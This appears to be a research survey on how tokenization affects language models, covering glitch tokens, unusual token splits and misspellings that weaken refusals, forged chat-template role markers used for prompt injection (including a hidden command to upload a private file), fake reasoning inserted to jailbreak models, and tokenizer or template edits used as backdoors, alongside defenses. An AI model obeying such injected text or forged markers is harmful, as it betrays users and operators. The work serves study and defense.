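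GPT-4o's vocabulary contains several phrases that appear to come from Chinese advertisements, including " 天天中彩票APP", roughly "win the lottery every day app". Land and Bartolo found them while looking for under-trained tokens. The phrases suggest that the tokenizer's corpus contained a lot of Chinese spam. If these tokens are under-trained, OpenAI probably either removed much of that spam before training the model or used different text, but it's impossible to tell which from the vocabulary alone.

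Access to the weights allows a firmer conclusion, because the embeddings indicate how much the model itself trained on each entry. OpenAI otherwise discloses little, but the weights of its gpt-oss model are public, so researchers can analyze them this way. Lennart Finke published one such analysis in 2025, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, which Tang and colleagues cite as evidence that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5.

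However, a string can have a vocabulary entry without being widespread. BPE counts occurrences, not documents, so one repetitive file can be enough. The developers of StarCoder2, a programming model, published their tokenizer's training data, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document that repeats placeholder Latin. GPT-2's vocabulary has entries for the garbled characters "ÃÂ" repeated 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times. According to *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, the longer ones come from archive.org, where a few old comments contain hundreds of thousands of these characters.

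Missing vocabulary entries also provide evidence about a tokenizer's training data. GPT-2's tokenizer needs three tokens for the full-width comma, one of the most common characters in Chinese. The same post concludes that OpenAI almost certainly left Chinese out of the tokenizer's corpus on purpose. The inference that Chinese was absent is sound, but the claim that OpenAI excluded it deliberately is speculation.

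Odd vocabulary entries can also reveal processing errors or show that a model reuses parts of another. The vocabulary of Yi 9B includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because software turned the code for a line break, "\n", into "n". Land and Bartolo found that one of Mistral's closed models could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which supported evidence from a leak that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2.

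### Known harms and security claims

The best-documented harm is that a model misreads a string and answers a different question. Li and colleagues asked an OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome and got a sensible answer. When they deleted the space in "The Nitrome", the tokenizer produced the glitch token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes. In a similar case from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts.

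Such errors also occur in realistic tasks. Tang and colleagues put 2,000 glitch tokens into questions about named things, sentences to copy and code to complete. Average accuracy across five models was 45%, and GlitchPatch raised it to 68%. The text was the same in both conditions, so the original tokens caused much of the failure. These inputs are uncommon in ordinary use. Even on the broad definition, only about 1.9% of items in the four standard benchmarks contained a glitch token, but the rate was 7.6% for programming problems, where unusual names are common.

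A glitch token can also end or derail an answer. Land and Bartolo report that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o responded to some of these strings by inventing text or repeating themselves, and that one Chinese character seemed to make GPT-4o stop writing. An attacker could put such a string in a web page or database that an AI agent reads. This would disrupt the agent's work without giving the attacker control over what it does next.

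There is much less evidence for claims that glitch tokens help people get around refusals. Land and Bartolo mention the possibility, as do Wu and colleagues, but both groups cite earlier work instead of testing the idea themselves.

Tang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, adding a randomly chosen glitch token to every request. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests, and to 6.1% when GlitchPatch split the tokens differently. Since the wording did not change, the glitch tokens themselves seem to have weakened the refusals. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers didn't test the requests without the added string, so we don't know how often these models would have complied anyway. An AI model judged the answers, and it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on a sample. The rates of unsafe answers ranged from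 17% for Llama-3.1-70B to 31% for Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model, and the test included none of the leading closed models.

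## Unusual splits of the same text: understanding and refusals

When a familiar sentence is split into tokens in an unusual way, the resulting sequence is new to the model. Instruction-tuned models can still answer most English questions split this way, but they seem to refuse harmful requests less reliably. Several groups of researchers think this difference explains why some jailbreaks work.

### Twenty benchmarks in unfamiliar pieces

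Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models questions from 20 English benchmarks in three forms: the canonical segmentation, a random segmentation and single characters. They made the random segmentations only by splitting canonical tokens into smaller ones. They then calculated how much of its canonical score each model kept. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 87.3% on GSM8K with the canonical segmentation and 81.2% with the random segmentation, so it kept 93% of its score (81.2 / 87.3).

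The table shows the average over all 20 benchmarks and the scores on one of them, ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Kept with random splits | Kept with single characters | ARC-Challenge, canonical | ARC-Challenge, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.2 | 62.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% | 77.0 | 39.6 |

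Multiple-choice tests make the weaker models look more robust than they are, because random guessing gets some answers right. Most ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. OLMo kept 51% of its score on this test but only 28% of its lead over guessing, since (39.6 − 25) / (77.0 − 25) = 0.28. By the same calculation, Llama kept 72% and Qwen 97%. Qwen handles unusual splits well on this test, while OLMo loses most of its ability to answer.

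Even Qwen did much worse on one task, the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Its score fell from 72.4% to 55.6%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Finer splits generally hurt performance more than coarser ones.

All three models kept more of their performance when writing a free-form answer than when picking an option. Zheng and colleagues noticed that models write in canonical tokens even when the prompt isn't canonical. They suggest that a longer answer helps because the model can increasingly rely on its own canonically split text.

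These results are for English, which is a favorable case. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in several other languages.

### Fluent answers come with instruction tuning

Base models, which have had only pretraining, respond much worse to unusual splits. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 everyday requests split into single characters, then measured what fraction of the output words were among the 10,000 most common in English. The better model scored only 0.317. In one example, a user who likes to host guests asks for a recipe. The model's reply begins "I aam glade tio hear" but goes on to mention guests and the home, so the model had picked up some of the request.

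The developers of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 (a family built on Llama) released versions of their models from each stage of training, so Zheng and colleagues could check when the garbling stops. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations.

To find out which part of fine-tuning helps, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model several times, changing one thing each time. Normal fine-tuning raised the spelling score to 0.786. Without any markers between the user's message and the reply, the score was 0.07. It was 0.181 when the researchers kept the markers but replaced the conversations with single passages cut in two, so that the "reply" only continued the "message". Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked well in place of the special tokens. So the model seems to need both real exchanges and a clear sign of where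 the request ends.

The proposed explanation is that a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens resembles a misspelled one, since a typo also breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens. A base model continues a document in the same style, so it should continue one full of apparent typos with more typos. An instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in clean prose no matter how the user writes.

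Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. They asked it to repeat a word split into unusual tokens, and the base version was right 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. They also showed it a misspelled word in canonical tokens next to a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The two versions scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This result is weaker evidence, because a model that didn't understand the task would get a similar score. But the first result shows that the base model can recognize words it would garble in a longer reply.

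### Agreement between segmentations inside the model

If base models recognize oddly split words, the ability must develop during pretraining. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, looked for it in versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining. They gave each version programming problems in canonical and alternative segmentations and recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers a layer computes, at the last token of the prompt. For each layer, they subtracted one state from the other:

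x = h(alternative) − h(canonical)

If the model treated the two segmentations identically, x would be zero. The average of x over many alternative segmentations measures whether unusual splits shift the hidden state in a shared direction. Its variance measures how much the alternatives differ in their effect.

Both measures shrank considerably during pretraining but did not reach zero. In the last layer, however, the average shift grew. The model therefore learns to bring different segmentations of the same text closer together in most layers, but some differences remain when it predicts the next token.

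When Jain and colleagues added typos to the prompts and tokenized them normally, the average shift again shrank in every layer they examined except the last. This suggests that the model is learning a general tolerance of messy text rather than something specific to segmentation.

The contrast between the last layer and the others may be smaller than it looks. In this model, the final hidden state differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, which rescales the numbers. Since x is an absolute difference, not divided by the size of the hidden state, this rescaling could account for part of the growth.

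Jain and colleagues also checked how often the model wrote working programs for HumanEval problems. With alternative segmentations, its success rate rose gradually during pretraining and jumped at supervised fine-tuning. The rate with canonical segmentation followed the same pattern but stayed higher. The fine-tuned model solved a few problems only with alternative segmentations, though sampling several answers to the canonically segmented prompt found solutions more efficiently.

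Zheng and colleagues point to instruction tuning as the stage when models learn to handle unusual splits, while Jain and colleagues see progress throughout pretraining. These findings may be compatible, since the first group measured the quality of the output and the second measured agreement inside the model. A base model can represent both versions of a prompt similarly in most layers and still predict different next words, because the most likely continuation of a seemingly misspelled document is more misspelling. One would expect a difference to remain in the last layer, which feeds directly into that prediction. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write clean text in either case. Neither group tested this combined account, and the internal measurements come from one model and one kind of prompt.

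### Rebuilding words from characters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for how models come to treat different splits of the same text alike. They gave instruction-tuned models questions split into single characters and looked for signs of the original tokens in the hidden states. At each layer, they compared the hidden state at every character with every token embedding in the vocabulary and kept the five best matches. They counted an original token as recovered if it appeared among these matches at any position in the prompt.

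At its best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the original tokens. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71%, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen2.5-7B recovered 51% to 55%. Long tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen, which recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters.

The models also use the recovered words. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that matched a recovered token from an early layer onward, accuracy fell substantially. Removing it only from a late layer onward made little difference, presumably because the model had already used the information. When they stopped the characters of a word from attending to each other in the first few layers, the models recovered fewer words and answered less accurately.

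Within a model family, larger models lost much less accuracy. On easy science questions split into single characters, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 percentage points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. Gemma 2 lost 33.7 points with 2 billion parameters and 3.5 with 9 billion.

Word recovery doesn't explain why some model families handle split text better than others. Llama-3.2-3B recovered more of the original tokens than Qwen2.5-7B did, yet it lost over 30 points on every benchmark, while Qwen lost fewer than 10. Either Qwen has another way to understand split text, or it represents words in a form that this measure doesn't detect.

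### Refusals of the same text

To refuse a harmful request, a model must both understand it and connect it with the examples from its refusal training. *Jailbroken* (2023) gives an early account of how this can fail through what it calls mismatched generalization, in which a model may understand inputs that its safety training never covered. The paper's example is Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned to follow instructions written this way, but their safety training probably contained few or no such requests.

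Unusual segmentation would be a less visible case of the same mismatch. The hypothesis is that a model's understanding extends to more unusual splits than its refusal training does. If a harmful request is split in nearly the canonical way, the model would understand and refuse it. If the split is very far from canonical, the model would no longer understand the request well enough to help. Harmful answers should be most common between these extremes.

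Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, tested this on models with one to seven billion parameters. To check understanding, they first asked the models 15 harmless multiple-choice questions, and accuracy declined smoothly as the segmentation moved away from the canonical one. They then gave the models harmful requests with the same text split into different tokens. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that did not refuse and were relevant to the request.

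The table shows mean scores on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The last column gives the best result from three earlier jailbreak methods, all of which change the text.

| Model | Canonical segmentation | Altered segmentation | Best method that changes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.429 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.447 |

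The text was the same in the first two columns, so the segmentation must have caused the higher scores. Scores also rose for all three models on two other collections of harmful requests. The largest increase was Llama's, from 0.176 to 0.517.

Most of these scores are still low. A mean of 0.275 could come from about a quarter of the answers complying fully or from a larger share complying in part. Geh and colleagues chose segmentations that weakened refusals, so their results show what an attacker could achieve, not what would happen with a random split.

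They looked more closely at how the score changes with distance from the canonical segmentation, but used only one harmful request, which is weak evidence for the shape of a curve. The canonical segmentation tended to score lowest. Llama's score rose and then fell as the splits became more unusual, as the hypothesis predicts. OLMo's score seemed to keep rising, perhaps because OLMo retained the meaning of the request better. That explanation may seem to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' tests, in which OLMo was the least robust model, but they compared it with a Llama model of eight billion parameters, while the Llama model here had one billion.

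The altered segmentations also made prompt injections more successful in all three models. Such an attack would be hard to carry out, because an attacker who hides instructions in a web page supplies only text, and the service that reads the page tokenizes it. Safety filters, which are separate models that screen requests, also depend on their own tokenizers. One such filter, LlamaGuard, classified 16% of the AdvBench requests as safe with the altered segmentations, compared with 3% normally.

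### Where misspelled requests lose the refusal

Few users can choose a model's tokens directly, but anyone can change them by misspelling a word. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) studied how small changes to the letters of a request, which left it readable to people, affect refusals in five models with four to eight billion parameters.

Among requests that the models had originally refused, the changes removed the refusal from the first token of the answer 80% to 100% of the time. But only 48% of these changed answers were harmful, ranging from 29% to 65% across the models, so between 38% and 48% of the refused requests led to a harmful answer. A test that checked only how the answer begins would have made the problem seem about twice as large.

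Li and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the refusal fails. This technique copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see which layers affect the outcome. They found the disruption in roughly the last 30% of layers. They then altered selected words and found that the disruption came from words that signal harm.

The researchers also searched three public safety datasets for deliberately fragmented text and found none in 30,000 examples. To test the search, they ran it on text they knew was fragmented. It caught at least 99% of cases at the levels of fragmentation that matter for attacks.

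Experiments with phonetic spellings, of the kind used in text messages, also suggest that a change in spelling can disrupt refusal inside the model while leaving understanding largely intact. The harmful requests mixed Hindi and English. The words that named the harm contributed most to a refusal by Llama-3-8B when they were spelled conventionally, but the tokenizer broke their phonetic spellings into fragments that contributed little. The hidden states for the two spellings matched until a certain layer and then diverged. Llama still understood the phonetically spelled requests, and about 95% of its answers were relevant.

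The analysis of individual words used only requests already known to work better with phonetic spelling than with conventional spelling, so it can illustrate how a refusal fails but cannot show how often this mechanism is responsible.

Both sets of experiments show a disruption in the later layers, which fits the idea that models rebuild words early on and decide how to respond later. But a model that has already rebuilt a word should be able to refuse as usual. Perhaps the rebuilt version is close enough to the original for the model to answer the question, but not to trigger what it learned in refusal training. None of these experiments tests that possibility.

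### Repairs and their side effects

Refusals may fail on fragmented text because the safety data contains none. To test whether adding some would help, Li and colleagues trained 55 versions of their models. Some of the training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. No DPO setting reliably stopped the attacks in the three model families that allowed a clean comparison.

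Supervised fine-tuning on fragmented prompts stopped the attacks in three of the five families, but the models then refused harmless requests more often. A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that a repair works. Li and colleagues therefore propose a paired test that includes harmless requests.

They conclude that the missing data is necessary for a repair but not sufficient, at least with their training method, which updated only a small set of added weights. In their experiments, adding the data didn't solve the problem, but this doesn't show that every solution needs it. The public datasets also don't show what the five models trained on, since developers often keep their safety data private.

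The work on phonetic spelling was more encouraging, because training a model to give equivalent outputs for the two spellings brought the diverging hidden states back together. However, matching hidden states don't guarantee that the model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on several segmentations makes models more robust on ordinary tasks, but they did not test refusals.

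### Is the tokenizer to blame?

Geh and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that segmentation can weaken refusals, because it changed only the segmentation. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, however, models gave fewer unsafe answers when glitch tokens were split into normal ones. An unusual split can therefore also strengthen refusals if it replaces a token the model handles badly with tokens it handles well.

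The experiments with misspellings are weaker evidence, because a misspelling changes both the text and the split. In the phonetic-spelling experiments, Llama gave harmful answers to 6% of the requests in English, 34% in conventionally spelled mixed Hindi and English, and 63% when the mixed text was spelled phonetically. About half of the increase came from mixing the languages. For Gemma, mixing the languages raised the rate from 24% to 65%, and phonetic spelling then lowered it to 55%. These figures don't support the claim that tokenization is the root cause. Mixing languages also changes the tokens, but the harmful answers may have increased because the models had less refusal training in mixed text.

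A better test would compare a misspelled request with the correctly spelled original, split into tokens as similarly as possible. Jain and colleagues compared typos with alternative segmentations on programming problems, though not at matched splits, and the model solved more problems when they contained typos than when they were segmented differently. The two changes clearly aren't interchangeable, but these were harmless tasks, so the result doesn't show how either change affects refusals. Byte-level models would offer another test, because a typo barely changes their input. If typos weakened their refusals as much as they do in models with tokenizers, the tokenizer could hardly be the main cause.

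In another explanation, the tokenizer plays no special part. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer, so anything that gets the model past a refusal in those tokens can lead to a harmful answer. The paper connects this weakness to several other attacks, including adding text to the end of a request and writing the beginning of the model's answer. Li and colleagues' finding that misspellings remove the refusal from the first token fits this account. An unusual split may be only one of many ways to disturb a refusal that depends on the first few tokens, in which case safety training that affects more of the answer could help without any change to the tokenizer.

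Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and it isn't clear how the results would change with size. Larger models understand unusual splits better, so there could be more requests that they understand but don't refuse. But if they also rebuild words more accurately, their refusals might transfer better too. The few results for commercial models come from altered text, not altered tokens. In the phonetic-spelling experiments, ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers was 10% in English, 25% in mixed text and 50% with phonetic spelling. The rates for its image generator were 20%, 29% and 65%, but one of Google's image models complied most often with the English requests. All of these systems are older than the leading models of late 2026.

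The attack with unchanged text doesn't work on a service that accepts only text. A service that accepts tokens could restore the canonical segmentation by converting the tokens to text and back before passing them to the model. Geh and colleagues note that this conversion can lose information, because different tokens in some vocabularies decode to the same text. This loss matters little for safety, since the model still receives what the tokenizer would normally produce.

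People who run an open model on their own computers can bypass such protections. But they can also retrain the model, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken its refusals, so controlling the segmentation adds little to what they can already do.

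## Tokens that mark who is speaking, and the files that define them

Before each reply, software joins the whole conversation into one sequence and uses special tokens to mark the role of each part. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's replies) and tool (results from programs the model calls, such as a web search). Many models also have a role for their own reasoning. The pattern for joining the parts is called the model's chat template.

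### A conversation as one sequence

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example in Llama 3's format. The developer's instruction is "Extract verbs from input", and the user's message begins with "Translate".

| Position | Token | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | marker for the start of the text | template |
| 1–3 | marker that opens a header, the word "system", marker that closes the header | template |
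| 4–7 | Extract, verbs, from, input | developer |
| 8 | marker that ends a turn | template |
| 9–11 | marker that opens a header, the word "user", marker that closes the header | template |
| 12 | Translate | user |

After the rest of the user's message, the template adds another end marker and a header with the word "assistant", and the model writes its reply from there. The reply should list the user's verbs, including "translate", without translating anything.

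The model gives the system instruction priority only if it has been trained to, because nothing in its architecture enforces that priority. The role markers have rows in the same embedding table as ordinary words, and attention lets the model combine tokens from any role. An operating system, by contrast, can mark part of memory as data, which prevents the processor from running anything stored there.

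A model learns the boundary between roles in training, so it can learn the wrong one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which it had to treat the user's message purely as data. The model became much better at resisting attempts to override the system prompt. But when they swapped the contents of the two roles, its output hardly changed, so it was recognizing instructions by the type of task rather than by role.

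Adding swapped examples to the training data helped, but the model still relied on how close an instruction was to the start of the text. In one test the model resisted every attack, but its success rate fell below 50% when the researchers put harmless sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction. Raising the position numbers of the main instruction, without changing any tokens, also made the model less likely to follow it.

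Training a model to resist prompt injection can even make it less sensitive to roles. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 requests that its system prompt told it to refuse, plus a line canceling the restriction. The original model refused 100% of the time when the line was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt, where it had real authority. After fine-tuning against prompt injection, the model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. It had apparently learned to disregard the line wherever it appeared.

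### Markers against writing style

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures which role a model assigns to a passage. The researchers placed identical passages of web text inside the markers for each of five roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's hidden states. Since only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. Ordinary conversations wouldn't isolate that effect, because text with a user marker usually also sounds like a user.

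The researchers then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With all markers removed, the average was 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user markers, it was still 85%, and the classifier gave the same text only a 2% probability of being user text.

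The pattern also appeared in 200 real conversations on each of four models. User messages placed inside tool markers, where a command hidden in a web page would appear, still scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output.

To test whether this affects behavior, Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning in the target model's style to harmful requests. The attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they rewrote the reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), which suggests that the models were not evaluating the argument.

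The classifier's scores also predicted which attacks would work, before the model had written anything. Across 626 attempts with the original and rewritten reasoning, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group that scored lowest as reasoning and 90% of the time in the group that scored highest. In another test, an agent summarized web pages containing a hidden command to upload a private file. The same command appeared in 212 different templates, some of which simply stated that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group that scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time in the group that scored highest.

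These results are good evidence that role confusion contributes to prompt injection, but weaker evidence that it is the whole cause. The experiments changed the wording around the command, which could affect the model in other ways. The classifier also detects only one kind of pattern in the hidden states, which may encode the true marker in a form the classifier misses.

In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues add that leading closed models now mostly resist fake reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount text that sounds like reasoning, rather than to check its marker. If so, a model might also discount its real reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model does next.

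### Keeping typed markers from becoming real ones

The basic safeguard is to never convert text from users and web pages into special tokens. Willison demonstrates this with Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. By default, its tokenizer converts text that spells out the assistant marker into token 32001, the real marker. With an option that Hugging Face added to its library in August 2023, the tokenizer splits the same text into six ordinary tokens. Willison cites Karpathy's comparison of the default behavior to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

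Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much the safeguard helps. They put an attacker's instruction between forged markers in a tool result and encoded the same text twice, with the markers as special tokens and as ordinary tokens. Ordinary tokens make the sequence longer, so in the comparison condition the researchers kept the special tokens and split nearby words until the lengths matched. The table shows how often the agent called a harmful tool the attacker had named.

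| Model | Forged markers as special tokens | Forged markers as ordinary tokens | Plain role labels, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

The safeguard lowered the success rate by about 60 percentage points on three models and by 8 points on Qwen3-8B. An earlier study found no effect on Qwen3-8B, but it measured the probability of the harmful call in cases where that probability was already close to 100%.

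These results complicate the idea that style matters more than markers, but the two studies ask different questions. Ye and colleagues show that a genuine tool marker does little to stop a model from treating a command as the user's when it sounds like the user, while Zhan and colleagues show that a forged marker can give a command much more authority. These findings can both be true if a model treats markers and style as separate signs that it should obey an instruction, and either sign can be enough.

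The safeguard leaves several problems. One is that some models still read a forged marker as a marker because of its spelling, even when it is encoded as ordinary tokens. Turning off Qwen3-8B's reasoning reduced the attack's success with ordinary tokens from 75.3% to 35.8%, which suggests that the model recognizes the marker by reasoning about the text.

The Hugging Face option also covers only tokens that the model's files declare as special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. Of these, 33 configurations, used by 255 models, did not declare the markers around tool calls or tool results as special, so the option left them intact. This gap is serious because agents read untrusted web pages through tool results.

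Attackers can also replace the forged markers with ordinary tokens that have similar embeddings. On Llama-3.1-8B, substituting the embedding of the nearest ordinary token fully restored the attack. The researchers also searched more than 100 alternative spellings for each model, and the best came within 2 to 12 points of the attack's success rate without the safeguard.

A more complete version of the safeguard tokenizes trusted and untrusted text separately and turns off recognition of all reserved tokens for the untrusted part. The software must then pass the token numbers straight to the model. If it turns them back into text and tokenizes the whole prompt again, any forged markers become real ones. Done this way, the safeguard closes the gap in coverage, but it can't stop attacks that rely on spelling, similar embeddings or plain persuasive text.

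### Putting the role into every token

Markers record a role only at the edges of a passage, while several newer methods attach it to every token. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned vector for the role to each token's embedding. The software chooses this vector based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't forge it by typing.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. It splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new pair has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. So the word "delete" has one embedding in an instruction and another in an email that the model is summarizing.

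The researchers trained six models with this change on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. They then tested each model by inserting an unrelated instruction into prompts, once as an instruction and once as data. The separation score is the share of inserted instructions followed in the first case that the model ignored in the second. The rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models that used only markers and a prompt explaining them.

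It also reduced average attack success on all four tests with instructions hidden in data. The largest relative drop was from 14.7% to 4.9%, and the smallest was from 45% to 36%. Results for individual models were less consistent, and attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded more often on one test (50.2% against 45.3%). When the user was the attacker, attack success fell by about 9 points on two tests, 3 on another and not at all on the last.

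The rotation itself seems to be responsible. When Zverev and colleagues gave the hidden instructions unrotated embeddings, the model followed them almost twice as often.

In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues' method did little better than markers. A classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the model's input, but in later layers this advantage mostly disappeared. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, address this by adding the role information again at every layer:

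x′ = x + s(layer, role)

Here x is a token's hidden state and s is a learned list of numbers for that layer and role. For Llama-3.1-8B with three roles, this adds only about 400,000 parameters.

They trained models with each method on examples of prompt injection, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or DPO. After this training, simple attacks almost never worked, whichever method was used. The table shows the success of a much stronger attack, which uses the model's weights to search for text that makes the model produce a chosen phrase.

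| Model | Training | Markers | Role added at input | Role added at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SFT | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SFT | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | DPO | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Adding the role at every layer worked best in all six comparisons, but the training method also mattered a lot. With DPO, ordinary markers on Llama-3.1-8B did nearly as well as the new method did with SFT. The test used 208 prompts and a single harmless target phrase, so it doesn't show how well the method would protect an agent over a long task.

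Position numbers can also mark who is speaking. Wang and colleagues leave a gap in the numbering between the system and user text. With a gap of 100 in the example above, the user's header would start at position 109 instead of 9, and "Translate" would move from 12 to 112. They report that this makes the model rely less on shortcuts.

All these methods need software to identify which text is data. That is easy for an email program, but harder in a chat where a user pastes an email into a message. The model also has to learn what the role information means, and it may ignore that information even though an attacker can't forge it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect protection is impossible when instructions and data share an embedding space without enforced separation. Attacks could still become rare without perfect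 protection.

Even perfect separation would not make an agent safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can corrupt what an agent does with its tools even if the agent follows no outside instructions. For example, an agent that copies the account number from a forged invoice could send money to the wrong account.

### The tokenizer file as a trusted component

The model's weights store what it has learned about token 9772, but a separate file determines which word maps to that token. Anyone who can edit that file can change the model's input without changing its weights.

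NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* demonstrates this with a BERT tokenizer and the sentence "deny all unauthorized users". Changing one number in the file gives "deny" the token for "allow":

| Tokenizer file | Token numbers for the sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |
| Edited | 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |

The user still sees "deny", but the model receives the sequence for "allow all unauthorized users". An edit can also affect the output, so that the model correctly chooses the token for "deny" but the software displays "allow". NVIDIA's example shows how an edit changes the meaning, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks happen. The attacker needs write access to the file, either where the developer downloads it or on the machine that runs the model. Someone with that access could often do other damage, but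 a small edit to a text file is easy to make and overlook.

*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) proposed replacing a model's tokenizer to change how the model handles chosen words without changing how it handles other text. Chat templates carry a similar risk. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how someone could replace the template inside a downloadable model file and republish the file with the original weights. Checking only the weights would miss either change.

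Developers can protect these files much as they protect other software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends cryptographic signatures and hashes (short fingerprints that change when a file changes). The checks should cover the weights, the tokenizer, the list of special tokens and the chat template. A hash helps only if it comes from a trusted source, since an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and its hash.

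NVIDIA recommends fixed versions, audits and runtime checks, because a startup script or a different cache folder can swap the file after an earlier check. It also recommends logging both tokens and text. In the example, the text log would show the correct sentence, but the change would be visible in the token numbers.

A developer can also keep a list of test sentences with their correct token numbers and check the tokenizer's output against it whenever the software starts. Converting a sentence to tokens and back is not enough, because an edited tokenizer could give a word the wrong number and still turn that number back into the original word. The list covers only the words in its sentences, so it supplements a check of the whole file but can't replace one.

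## Cutting and resizing images

Many services shrink a large image before the model processes it, so users and models routinely receive different versions. The model then cuts the image into patches. Both steps affect which details it can use. An edited tokenizer file can cause a similar mismatch in text, giving the model the word "allow" while the user reads "deny".

### From photo to embeddings

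A user might send a 12-megapixel phone photo (4,000 by 3,000 pixels) to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The camera's hardware has already processed the sensor's signal, and the service then fits the photo to its size limits.

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes two limits on images sent to Claude, one on the length of each side and one on the number of visual tokens, which each cover 28 by 28 pixels. The token limit usually decides the final size. For example, an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the standard tier's 1,568-pixel side limit, but it needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, which exceeds the 1,568-token limit. The service therefore shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels.

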